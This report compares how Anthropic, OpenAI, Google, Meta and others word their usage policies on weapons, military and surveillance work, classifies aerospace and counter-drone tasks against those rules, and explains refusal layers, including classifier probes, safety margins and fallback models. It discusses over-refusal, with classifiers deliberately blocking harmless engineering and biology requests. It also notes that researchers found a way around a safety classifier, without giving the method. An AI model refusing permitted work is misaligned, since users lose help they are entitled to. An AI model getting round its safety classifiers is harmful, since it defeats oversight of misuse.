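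Anthropic also changed its surveillance rule. In 2023, it forbade businesses to use its models for battlefield management, which it listed under covert tracking of individuals. It extended the ban to all users in 2024. The current rule also covers people's property, the analysis of data collected earlier, and work that improves someone else's surveillance tools. Including property matters in aerospace because radars and cameras usually track vehicles, and the operator may never identify their occupants or owners.

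Several of these edits closely match the published misuse cases, such as the Russian attack drones and the fire control specification in the torpedo project. Anthropic could ban those users under the older, vaguer text, so the new wording probably matters most to people who want to comply and need to know the limits.

### OpenAI since the end of its military ban

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, has a single line on weapons, which forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had the same line.

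OpenAI's rule is broader than Anthropic's in that it covers procurement, which includes lawful purchases. A defense ministry buyer who compares rifles on an ordinary ChatGPT account would seem to break OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's weapons clause. OpenAI's rule is much less specific about components. OpenAI does not mention software, parts or testing, so customers have to decide for themselves whether a signal filter for a missile's seeker, the sensor that finds the target, counts as weapons development. It probably does if they know the filter will be used in a missile.

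Until January 2024, OpenAI also had a general ban on military work. Biddle (2024), in *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*, reported for The Intercept that the policy had prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as separate examples. On January 10, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the list. Its changelog for that day describes an update to make the policies "clearer" and give more guidance for particular services.

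OpenAI said it made the edit to permit useful work that the old wording had left in doubt. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* quotes a spokesperson giving the example of a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The spokesperson said the company still barred customers from developing weapons, harming people or destroying property. Another spokesperson would not clarify whether the ban on harming others covered all military use apart from weapons development.

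The defense explains why OpenAI wanted a narrower rule, but "clearer" is a poor description of a revision that changed what customers may do. An engineer could be confident that the old text forbade a logistics tool for an army, whereas under the new text the tool was permitted or at least arguable. An aerospace firm with military clients would have had good reason to want notice of the change. OpenAI later gave further examples of work it considered consistent with its mission, none of which involved weapons. They included administrative help for the US Agency for International Development and bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

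OpenAI now controls military work mainly by requiring permission. Its policy forbids use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". The company used to require advance review more broadly. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications, and that November it dropped registration in favor of monitoring.

The policy also allows OpenAI to exempt partners from some of its restrictions. OpenAI decides case by case, considering who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. An exemption may require written terms and covers only the approved partner, use and conditions, so a company's approval for one project may not cover its next. The Pentagon contract described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the best-known arrangement with a military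 customer.

### The principles behind OpenAI's approvals

OpenAI published principles in July 2026 explaining how it decides on government and national security partnerships, and its current usage policy incorporates them. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says they cover both existing and future work. Under these principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, made without appropriate human judgment.

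Within those limits, the principles allow many military uses. OpenAI does not rule out offensive operations, on the grounds that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context. It also does not rule out help with targeting, though systems that automate substantial parts of targeting receive closer scrutiny. A human does not have to approve every action, but people must make informed decisions beforehand about what type of target a system may attack, for how long and over what area.

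Under these principles, the one-line weapons ban is a default for ordinary customers. An approved government partner could receive help with work that would cause another customer to lose their account. Critics of military AI may find the standard too permissive, since "appropriate" human judgment is a matter of degree and OpenAI decides what qualifies. In its favor, the standard requires more than a nominal human in the loop. OpenAI says it will consider whether the people reviewing a system's output have the time and understanding to overrule it.

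The principles are less useful to manufacturers because they cover how governments use AI and do not address companies that design weapons for governments. OpenAI expects its decisions to build up a body of "case law", but it promises to share them within the company, not with the public, so a contractor preparing an application would have no earlier rulings to consult.

### Google, Meta and other developers

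Other companies' usage policies range from a broad ban on military use to no mention of weapons. The policies described below date from 2024 and 2025. Companies revise them often, so an engineer relying on one should check for a newer version.

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, Google published AI Principles that listed applications the company itself would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead the development of AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI, including for national security. The revised principles refer instead to human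 oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The AI Principles guide what Google builds and sells, while its customers must follow the Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. The December 2024 version of that policy forbids illegal activity, violent extremism and tracking people without their consent, but has no specific rule on designing weapons. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The 2025 deletion removed Google's promise about its own work and did not change the rules for customers.

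Meta's acceptable use policy for its open-weight Llama models contains one of the broadest bans. The Llama 4 version, released in April 2025, forbids activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including military and warfare uses, weapon development, and anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology. The ban also covers the operation of transportation technologies, which on a strict reading could affect civilian aircraft. Since November 2024, however, Meta has allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and it later extended the permission to some allied countries.

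xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 was much narrower. It prohibited developing biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, along with critically harming human life, and did not name conventional weapons. Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services, as of 2025, concentrated on effects on individuals. It required human oversight of consequential decisions and forbade persistent tracking without valid consent.

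Open-weight licenses often contain no restrictions on use. The French company Mistral released models such as Mistral Small 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard software license that permits use for any purpose. The Chinese company Alibaba did the same with its Qwen3 models. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, prohibited military use "in any way" in its December 2024 license for V3, but in January 2025 it released R1 under the MIT license, which has no such term. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a predecessor of the model in Anthropic's drone tests, under a modified MIT license. The only added condition is that very large commercial products must display the model's name.

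Under a permissive license, the developer has no contractual complaint against a user who does weapons work, but export controls and criminal law still apply. Even DeepSeek's old ban would have been hard to enforce on users' own computers.

### The main terms side by side

| | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) | Google (December 2024) | Meta's Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
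| Weapons design | Forbidden | Forbidden | No specific rule | Forbidden |
| Weapon components | Forbidden, including software for targeting, fire control and engagement | No separate rule | No specific rule | No separate rule, but work under US arms-export regulations is forbidden |
| Military customers | May use Claude within the rules; battlefield management forbidden | Need approval for national security purposes | No specific rule | Military uses forbidden |
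| Surveillance | No tracking of people or their property without consent | No unauthorized monitoring or profiling with private data | No tracking of people without consent | Espionage forbidden |
| Exceptions | Contracts with certain governments | Case by case, for approved partners | Educational, scientific and similar purposes; public benefit | US national security agencies, their contractors and some allies |
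| Appeal route in the policy | No | Yes | No | No |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's current usage policies differ on defense work unrelated to weapons, such as the thermal analysis of a military communications satellite. Anthropic's policy allows an engineer at a defense contractor to use a model for this analysis if the task doesn't involve a prohibited use. Under OpenAI's policy, the engineer must first decide whether the satellite serves a national security purpose, and if it does, the work needs approval.

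### Objects, functions and legality

A company's weapons rule can forbid specific objects (such as missiles or explosives), specific functions (such as fire control), or whatever the law forbids. Most policies combine these methods, and each method fails on different requests.

A rule that bans work on a type of object is easy to understand. OpenAI's ban on developing weapons covers every stage of a missile project, even formatting the test plan, because the finished product is a missile. The ban applies whether or not the user uses technical vocabulary. But it is hard to apply when the model or a reviewer doesn't know what the object is, as when a request concerns only a Kalman filter. This type of rule can also cover more than it needs to, since writing a safety manual for a weapon's storage crate might count as weapons development.

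Rules about functions work better for parts. Anthropic's reference to targeting and fire control covers code that calculates when to release a payload, even if the user calls the vehicle an agricultural drone. It also covers civilian hardware that someone is converting into a weapon. But the names of functions can mislead, since "targeting" is also an everyday word in advertising and medicine, and a spacecraft docking system has to aim at a target too. Functions at a lower level than fire control, such as position estimation and flight stabilization, are not specific to weapons, and banning them would prevent much of aerospace engineering.

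Forbidding only illegal weapons work is the least intrusive standard. It allows licensed manufacturers to do their ordinary business but excludes smugglers and terrorists, and the AI company doesn't have to judge for itself which weapons are legitimate. But much weapons work is legal where it takes place. A government's missile program usually complies with that government's laws, even if it endangers neighboring countries. The standard would also do little to stop a state institute from designing an electronic warfare suite.

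Two of Anthropic's rules may not cover the Moscow purchasing case because of their wording. The weapons section forbids circumventing export controls to acquire weapons, but the magnetometers, solar-cell wafers and oxygen systems on the user's list are not weapons. The general rule on illegality forbids violating laws "in your jurisdiction", and a buyer in Russia may not be breaking Russian law by evading European trade controls. A policy that relied on legality would therefore need to specify whose law applies. Anthropic had another ground for a ban, because it does not offer Claude in Russia and prohibits access from unsupported regions.

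Intelligence gathering is also hard to handle under all three methods. The user who studied foreign microwave weapons collected public information, which is usually legal, and did not design anything in those sessions. If the user's purpose was to copy the weapon, as Anthropic believes, the research was a step in weapons development, and an object rule covers it. A historian or arms-control analyst could ask many of the same questions without breaking any rule.

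Anthropic's current section uses all three methods, so it covers conventional weapons more broadly than the other policies do. It also gives customers more terms to interpret. OpenAI's single line is easier to remember, but it leaves whoever reviews the account or the application to make the hard decisions.

### What the policies leave open

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines "weapon" in its usage policy. Both policies clearly cover missiles and bombs, but neither addresses devices that disable a target without destroying it, such as jammers. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link delivers no "lethal or destructive force" in the ordinary sense, but armies consider jamming part of electronic warfare and might use it to clear the way for an attack.

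Neither text mentions launch vehicles or satellites. Anthropic forbids "weapons delivery systems" and presumably does not mean every rocket, but it gives no test for telling a launcher from a missile at the design stage. Its hardware rules mention airspace, roads and waterways but not orbit.

OpenAI doesn't define "national security purposes." The phrase clearly covers an intelligence agency's own use, but it is much less clear whether it covers a parts supplier whose civilian valve also flies on a military satellite. The supplier may not know every customer. If the phrase covers any product that a military might buy, much of the aerospace industry would need approval for routine work. OpenAI's principles focus on governments and their agencies, which suggests a narrower meaning but doesn't confirm it.

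Anthropic's 2023 usage policy invited businesses to email the company with questions about whether a use was permitted. The current policy gives the same address only for reporting problems with the model's outputs.

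## Where the rules fall on space, counter-drone and defense tasks

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines "weapon", so an engineer on an ordinary account has to judge from the published rules whether a task is allowed. The table gives likely answers for ten tasks. These are interpretations of the two companies' public terms, not company rulings, and they assume the user describes the project honestly and has no government contract or special approval. "Unclear" means a reasonable reader could decide either way.

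| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal design of a commercial satellite | Clearly allowed | Clearly allowed |
| Trajectory planning for a commercial launch vehicle | Clearly allowed | Clearly allowed |
| Docking with an uncooperative satellite, with its owner's consent | Clearly allowed | Clearly allowed |
| Flight-termination system with an explosive charge | Unclear | Unclear, leaning toward allowed |
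| Body armor for soldiers | Clearly allowed | Unclear |
| Supply software for an army | Clearly allowed | Clearly barred without approval |
| Radar simulator for training air-defense crews | Unclear | Clearly barred without approval |
| Radio jammer for a government that may lawfully use it | Unclear | Clearly barred without approval |
| Drone detection and tracking at a civilian airport | Unclear | Clearly allowed |
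| Interceptor that destroys drones | Clearly barred | Clearly barred |

### Spacecraft and launch vehicles

Thermal design is the easiest case. Keeping a satellite's battery within its temperature limits doesn't involve using force or tracking people, so neither policy prohibits it. If the satellite is military, OpenAI's approval rule for national security purposes applies. If it carries a weapon, the work is also a hard case under Anthropic's policy. Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense program, aims to put US weapons in space, according to a March 2026 wire story in The Republic, and an orbiting interceptor needs radiators like any other spacecraft. The radiator isn't one of the "weapons functionalities" in Anthropic's policy, but the policy also forbids designing weapons, and the interceptor is a weapon.

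A trajectory planner calculates how a launch vehicle should steer, and when it should drop each stage, to reach orbit. The Yemeni group's ballistic missile would have needed similar calculations. But Anthropic's ban on "weapons delivery systems" depends on the payload being a weapon, so it doesn't cover a rocket carrying a commercial satellite. A request is harder to classify if the path ends on the ground and the user doesn't say what is landing. Asking for accuracy doesn't show that the object is a weapon, because reusable boosters also have to land on a precise spot.

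An uncooperative satellite can't help the spacecraft approaching it, usually because it is dead or tumbling. Its owner may still have agreed to the approach, and a company that removes debris under a contract with the owner breaks no rule. Without the owner's consent, several rules might apply. Anthropic forbids tracking people's property without consent and disrupting telecommunication networks, and OpenAI forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Seizing a rival's working communications satellite would break both companies' rules, even if the approach software were identical to the debris remover's.

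A flight-termination system ends the flight of a rocket that strays toward people. Some systems shut off the engines, and work on those appears to be allowed under both policies. Others break up the vehicle with an explosive charge. Anthropic forbids customers to develop "explosives" as well as weapons, so a literal reading of the ban would cover the charge, which delivers destructive force. A reading based on the ban's purpose would favor allowing the work, because the system exists to save lives. OpenAI mentions explosives only as a category of weapon, so its policy seems more likely to allow the work.

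The type of rocket also matters. Missiles on test ranges carry termination systems too, and Anthropic's ban on software and components for testing weapons would probably cover those systems even if they contained no explosive.

### Armor, logistics and radar

Anthropic's policy lets an engineer model how a ceramic plate absorbs a bullet, whoever will wear the vest, because armor only stops force. That reasoning would not cover designing a better bullet to test the plate. Under OpenAI's policy, the buyer matters. A vest for journalists needs no permission, but one for soldiers or police could count as serving national security or law enforcement purposes, both of which need approval.

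Anthropic's policy does not forbid ordinary military supply work, such as ordering spare parts for an air force. Whether it allows work on ammunition supply is less clear. Software that tracks crates of shells in a warehouse looks like any other inventory system, but software that sends shells to a gun battery based on its planned targets comes close to helping operate the gun. OpenAI's approval rule appears to cover all of this work, since software that runs an army's supply lines serves national security in any ordinary sense.

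The Pentagon, the largest military customer, doesn't depend on the public terms for such work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, including the contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Each contract is worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

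A radar simulator calculates what a radar would detect. Both policies allow its use for training air-traffic controllers, but training air-defense crews with one could be a problem under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic forbids software for "the testing or operation of weapons", and a trainer that reproduces a missile battery's controls might count as part of the battery, even though it doesn't aim or fire anything.

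The scenario behind a task can determine whether it breaks the rules. The Chinese electronic warfare suite ranked targets in Taiwan and modeled the reach of defenses similar to Patriot and THAAD, two American missile defense systems. By banning the researcher's accounts, Anthropic in effect judged the suite as a whole, so the ban doesn't establish that the radar physics alone would have broken the rules.

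### Jamming

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with a stronger one. US law forbids private companies from operating jammers, so a business that used one to protect its own warehouse would break both AI companies' rules against illegal activity.

Anthropic's policy is harder to apply when a government agency may lawfully jam drones. The policy leaves open whether a jammer is a weapon, but its critical infrastructure rule might cover the device anyway, since that rule forbids disrupting telecommunication networks, emergency services and transportation systems. A hobby drone's control link is not a telecommunication network in the usual sense, but a powerful jammer can also cut off phones and satellite navigation nearby. An engineer could reduce the legal and safety risk by limiting the jammer's range and frequencies, but the policy might still forbid it.

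Work on receivers that resist interference is less likely to break the rules if the receiver is for an airliner or a delivery drone than if it is for a missile, where it would be a component of a weapon.

### Counter-drone work, stage by stage

Counter-drone systems are the hardest case because one product can include both a sensor that any airport might buy and a device that shoots drones down. Demand for them is growing. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that US agencies signed a memorandum in November after a surge of unauthorized drone flights over sensitive American sites.

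**Detection** means establishing that something is in the air, using any combination of radar, cameras, microphones and radio receivers. Neither company has a rule against detecting aircraft, and an alarm that reports a drone near a runway isn't a weapon. For detection at a military base, the customer would still need OpenAI's approval.

**Tracking** means following the object over time. Anthropic bans tracking people's property without their consent. A drone is property and an intruding pilot hasn't consented, so the rule, read literally, would bar an airport from using Claude to build a drone tracker. Anthropic almost certainly didn't intend that, since most of the rule's examples concern watching people. But one example is battlefield management, so an army's tracker is more likely to fall under the ban than an airport's. OpenAI's nearest rule concerns people's private or sensitive information,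 which an aircraft's position usually isn't.

Tracking is also the first stage at which Anthropic's ban on software for targeting, fire control and engagement can apply. Whether it applies depends more on where the tracker's data goes than on the algorithm. Displaying a track on a controller's screen isn't targeting, but the same tracker written to point a gun is part of the gun. A supplier who sells one tracker for both uses may not know which rule applies.

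**Identification** covers tasks that differ greatly in sensitivity. Telling a quadcopter from a gull is harmless, but telling a friendly drone from a hostile one is usually a step toward a decision to attack. Finding the pilot is the most sensitive task because it means locating a person. Airport police want to find pilots so they can stop them, but Anthropic's surveillance rule forbids locating people without their consent, and OpenAI requires approval for law enforcement purposes. An army may want the pilot's position so it can attack it. The Russian attack-drone team had Claude build a module for finding opposing drone operators and a layer for detecting sounds.

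**Electronic defeat** stops a drone without hitting it, either by jamming its control link or navigation signal, or by taking over the link and landing the drone somewhere safe. A takeover causes less collateral disruption than jamming, but the AI companies' policies prohibit it more explicitly. Anthropic forbids gaining unauthorized access to devices, and OpenAI forbids breaching another's system. Neither company's public policy makes an exception for trespassing devices. Anthropic does permit security research with the system owner's authorization, so a manufacturer could test a takeover tool on its own drones.

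"Engagement" might also cover electronic defeat, since a military operator would say that a jammer had engaged a drone. But Anthropic's policy uses the word for the engagement functions of weapons, so it covers jamming only if a jammer is a weapon. There is much less doubt that a system that stops drones with physical force is a weapon.

**Capture by net** is the stage on which careful readers are most likely to disagree. It involves physical contact, but the aim is to bring the drone down intact. The net arguably delivers no destructive force, especially if a parachute lowers the drone. However, the software has to choose a moving object, pursue it and decide when to fire, which sounds like targeting and engagement except for the result. OpenAI's policy is no clearer, because many people would call a net-firing drone a weapon even though few would call the net itself one.

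If Claude steered the net carrier without human approval, Anthropic's hardware rules would also apply. They require a safe stop when the connection is lost, which is sensible near a crowd but would let an attacker disable the defense by cutting the link.

**Physical destruction** fairly clearly counts as "lethal or destructive force". Guns, missiles, lasers and drones that ram other drones are designed to wreck their targets, and the phrase isn't limited to force against people. High-power microwaves that burn out a drone's electronics probably count too, although they leave the airframe intact. Both policies prohibit ordinary customers from using the models to develop these devices.

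OpenAI's ban depends on the finished product rather than the stage of development, so it could cover work on the detector for a gun that shoots down drones. Under Anthropic's text, an engineer at the company making the gun has a better argument for using the model on the general-purpose sensor, but not on the gun's software. That separation may be hard to maintain in practice because the sensor team usually has to test its output with the gun.

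### Should defensive systems be exempt?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued for an exemption in the podcast interview that The Republic covered. He asked who could oppose a laser that autonomously shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. He also described having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might not be able to make out the target, and that an autonomous shot would carry little risk because it would happen in space.

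The argument has two strengths. A drone has nobody aboard, so a correct interception kills no one in the air, while a refusal to intercept may lead to deaths on the ground. Attackers can also already use open-weight models, so a rule that stops only law-abiding engineers gives attackers an advantage. The argument is weaker over a city, where debris falls on people and a mistaken identification could send an interceptor toward a crewed aircraft.

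Anthropic has accepted part of this argument for the US government. Its December 2025 contract proposal would have allowed wide use of its models for cyber and missile defense, according to a person familiar with the proposal cited in NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Amodei told the Pentagon in February 2026 that Claude could be used to automate missile defense.

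The two sides dispute how the subject first came up. People familiar with the administration's view told Albergotti that Amodei had said officials should check with Anthropic during an attack. An Anthropic spokesman called that claim "patently false". Under either account, Anthropic's public usage policy has no missile defense exemption for ordinary customers.

Michael said Anthropic had offered one exemption for the hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. He was not satisfied with exemptions because he couldn't predict every use the military might have over the next 20 years. His examples support a defensive exemption, but he concluded that the Pentagon should not need one.

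The main reply to the defensive argument is that interceptors and attack drones need much of the same software. An interceptor has to find a moving object, follow it, predict where it will be and steer to meet it. An attack drone has to do the same with a vehicle on a road, as the models did in Anthropic's strike test. An engineer would still need to adapt and test the interceptor software, because a car among trees looks different from an object against open sky, and closing speeds differ. But much of the work would already be done, and a written promise to use the software only against drones wouldn't make it harder to adapt.

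The distinction between defensive and offensive systems can be slight. TURDEF's *Anduril Announces Partnership with OpenAI* lists counter-drone equipment from the US defense contractor Anduril, and calls one interceptor a "loitering munition" and another a "kamikaze UAV", both common names for attack drones. Defensive systems can also support an offensive by protecting an advancing army from drones.

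In its closest ruling on the question, Anthropic banned the account behind the torpedo project for breaking the rule against designing weapons, even though the project's purpose was to protect ships. The user had also broken the company's rules on supported regions, so the case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a shipbuilder in a supported country such as Norway. It does indicate that calling a fire control system defensive doesn't exempt it from the weapons ban.

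Intent is also hard to check. The same user, who claimed to be a US defense supplier, could have used an exemption open to anyone who typed the word "defensive". A narrower exemption is easier to justify. Anthropic could state that it permits detecting and tracking unauthorized aircraft, which would remove the odd result for airports and give attackers little that they can't get elsewhere. An exemption for interceptors makes more sense when the company knows who the customer is and what they will build.

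OpenAI's July 2026 principles no longer rely on the distinction. When a system is intended for targeting, OpenAI directs reviewers to consider its role in the process, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it. A drone detector would easily pass on those criteria, while an autonomous laser would need limits that people set in advance. This approach handles dual-use software better than a label does, but engineers get no answer until OpenAI has reviewed their project.

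### OpenAI's partnership with Anduril

OpenAI itself relied on the defensive label when it entered this field. On December 4, 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes Lattice, a software platform for defense systems. The companies said they would improve US counter-drone systems and "their ability to detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats", according to the announcement reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024).

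OpenAI and Anduril planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations. NextGenDefense gives GPT-4 and o1, two of OpenAI's leading models at the time, as examples of what the companies would combine with Lattice. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) describes counter-drone systems as the initial focus. According to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024), the stated benefit was that operators could assess threats faster and more accurately.

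Assessment comes in the middle of the counter-drone sequence, around identification. The word "respond" in the announcement extends to later steps. It could mean that a model summarizes the options for a human operator or that it helps carry out the interception, and a weapons ban would apply very differently to each.

Some OpenAI employees immediately doubted that the company could limit the technology to defense against drones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. In internal messages, they asked how OpenAI would prevent its use against crewed aircraft. This was a fair question, because the announcement listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats. Executives replied that the collaboration with Anduril concerned only defensive systems. The Decoder notes that Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable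 of lethal attacks.

That reply is the closest OpenAI has come to a ruling on counter-drone work. It means OpenAI considered at least one such project compatible with its weapons ban, but that was OpenAI's own project with a partner it had chosen. A start-up building a similar product on an ordinary account can't rely on the reply.

There is little public evidence of what the partnership between OpenAI and Anduril has produced. In October 2025, Anduril won a US Army competition for counter-drone fire control (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). Anthropic's policy forbids fire control by name. The award shows that Anduril's counter-drone business has moved well beyond assessment, but it doesn't establish that the winning product uses OpenAI's models.

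The war with Iran in 2026 revived interest in the partnership. daily.dev's *Where OpenAI's technology could show up in Iran*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, lists three possible but unconfirmed uses of OpenAI's models in the conflict: counter-drone defense through Anduril, help with choosing targets, and office administration.

OpenAI's later limits also affect what it could contribute. In February 2026, during negotiations with the Pentagon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would deploy its models in the cloud and not on "edge systems", a category that Fortune (2026) says could include aircraft and drones. A cloud model could still help an operator interpret sensor data, but it would be a poor choice for steering an interceptor, which can't wait for a distant server or risk losing its connection. In July, OpenAI described its expanding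 defensive work with governments as "particularly cyber and biosecurity" and did not mention air defense.

### Drone swarms and other military projects

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since sought roles in a $100 million Pentagon contest, announced in January 2026, to develop voice-controlled software for drone swarms. A defense official indicated that the drones were for offensive use and said the way people interact with them would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems", according to a Bloomberg story in ThePrint. Later stages call for sharing information about targets and, eventually, for operation from "launch to termination".

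OpenAI joined two of the companies that the Pentagon selected for a drone swarm trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Anthropic submitted a similar bid and lost. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that the company proposed using Claude to translate orders and coordinate the drones, but not to make targeting or weapons decisions, and that humans would be able to monitor the system and shut it down.

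Under Anthropic's current public policy, an ordinary customer could not safely take on the same job, because a translator that relays orders to armed drones is part of how a commander operates them, even if it never selects a target. Anthropic added its explicit ban on software for operating weapons after making the bid. A translator for unarmed survey drones could use much of the same code and would not break any weapons rule.

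In February 2025, the French developer Mistral and the German defense company Helsing announced that they would develop models for military use that combine vision, language and action. Two months later, Meta and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton announced that they had sent a version of Llama to the International Space Station to support research in orbit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms would both clearly allow the space station project. Helsing's work would need OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic's ordinary customers could do such work only where it did not involve weapons or battlefield management.

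## How a written rule becomes a refusal

Suppose an engineer at a company that makes airport drone detectors asks Claude to fix some tracking code. The code predicts where a small flying object will be in two seconds, so that a camera can follow it. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't mean to forbid this work, but nobody there compares the request with the policy before the engineer gets a reply. Automated systems determine whether that reply is an answer, a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, and people get involved only later, if at all.

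### The model's trained judgment

A developer trains its model until the model's answers tend to follow a document describing how it should behave, rather than having the model look up the usage policy for each request. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the later stages of training as aimed at an assistant whose behavior matches the constitution's values. Training produces tendencies, not guarantees, so a model may help with a request and then decline a slightly different version of it.

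Both documents have the model judge dual-use requests by their detail and context. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec separate general explanation from detailed, actionable steps toward harm. A chemistry student who asks why some compounds explode can get a high-level answer, while someone who seems to be planning an attack should get a refusal. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lists considerations to weigh, including how likely and severe the harm is and how much the answer adds to what is freely available. It reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, which include CBRN weapons capable of mass casualties but not conventional weapons, so a request about a missile or an armed drone calls for judgment.

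Both documents also address claims the model can't check. Under the Model Spec, a model may use a plausible statement about someone's job to interpret an ambiguous request, but should remember that people lie. The constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting, then choosing the response that would work best across the group. The model should decline a task that is dangerous enough even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, but it can help with a task that could do little harm even if most senders have bad intentions.

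On that reasoning, the drone-detector engineer should get help. Most people who ask how to keep a camera on a moving object have innocent purposes, and the method is in textbooks. If the engineer adds that they work for an airport supplier, that should count a little in their favor, though the person behind the torpedo project also claimed to be a legitimate supplier. Although both models were trained on the same constitution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

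### Instructions from the business in between

Many engineers use a model inside another company's product. That company writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt can restrict the model to certain subjects. It can also supply missing context, such as the fact that the product serves certified avionics engineers, but the usage policy still applies.

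Anthropic reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations. A developer who connects to the model directly, without those instructions, may see different behavior.

An intermediary can also make a refusal harder to understand. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user posted an error message that cited Anthropic's usage policy but gave no reason. Someone explained that the message came from Anthropic's safety systems and recalled that words like "explode" and "destroy" in another user's game code had apparently caused trouble. If that guess about the words is right, rocket engineers could have the same trouble, because they routinely write about separation charges and destruct commands.

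### Classifiers on the request and the answer

Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs as it runs, and they can block a request that the model would have answered. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals, although a developer's software may receive the same "refusal" status for both.

The cybersecurity filter on Claude Opus 5 works in two stages, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On every request, a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probe passes anything it flags to the second stage.

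A block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard a partial answer. Someone using a coding agent could therefore lose a partly written function.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, calls this a safety margin. The margin means that a classifier may still catch a harmful request that looks slightly more innocent than usual, but it also causes more wrongful refusals. Anthropic accepted a larger margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter than for any earlier launch. After Amazon researchers found a way around that filter in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging, so it could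 flag a satellite programmer's task that has nothing to do with weapons.

Retraining can also reduce wrongful refusals. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, described the permitted uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in its tests. Most of the benefit went to health and educational questions, while professional work in virology and toxicology stayed blocked. Similar improvements to a weapons classifier might help aerospace students before they helped working engineers.

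### An answer from another model

Developers can have Anthropic's system send a blocked request to another Claude model instead of returning a refusal. The other model is either one that Anthropic recommends for that type of block or one from the developer's own list of up to three. Anthropic recommends no substitute for some types of block, and in those cases the refusal stands under the default setting. The 2025 sample code in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* was more disruptive than rerouting, because it reset the conversation after a block.

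For about an hour after the switch, the system usually sends requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute model, including requests that no classifier would have flagged. The response data includes the name of the model that answered, but whether the engineer sees it depends on the product.

An answer from a weaker model is often better than none, but it is less welcome in flight software, where Opus 5 could fly simulated routes that Sonnet 5 could not. An engineer who doesn't notice the switch to a weaker model may conclude that the problem is harder than it is, as they might after a deflection.

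### Review of the whole account

Each layer so far works from a single conversation at most. Other layers can connect several.

| Layer | What it works from | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's trained judgment | The current conversation, including instructions and any files supplied | While answering |
| Business's instructions | What the business expects of its users in general | Before the first message |
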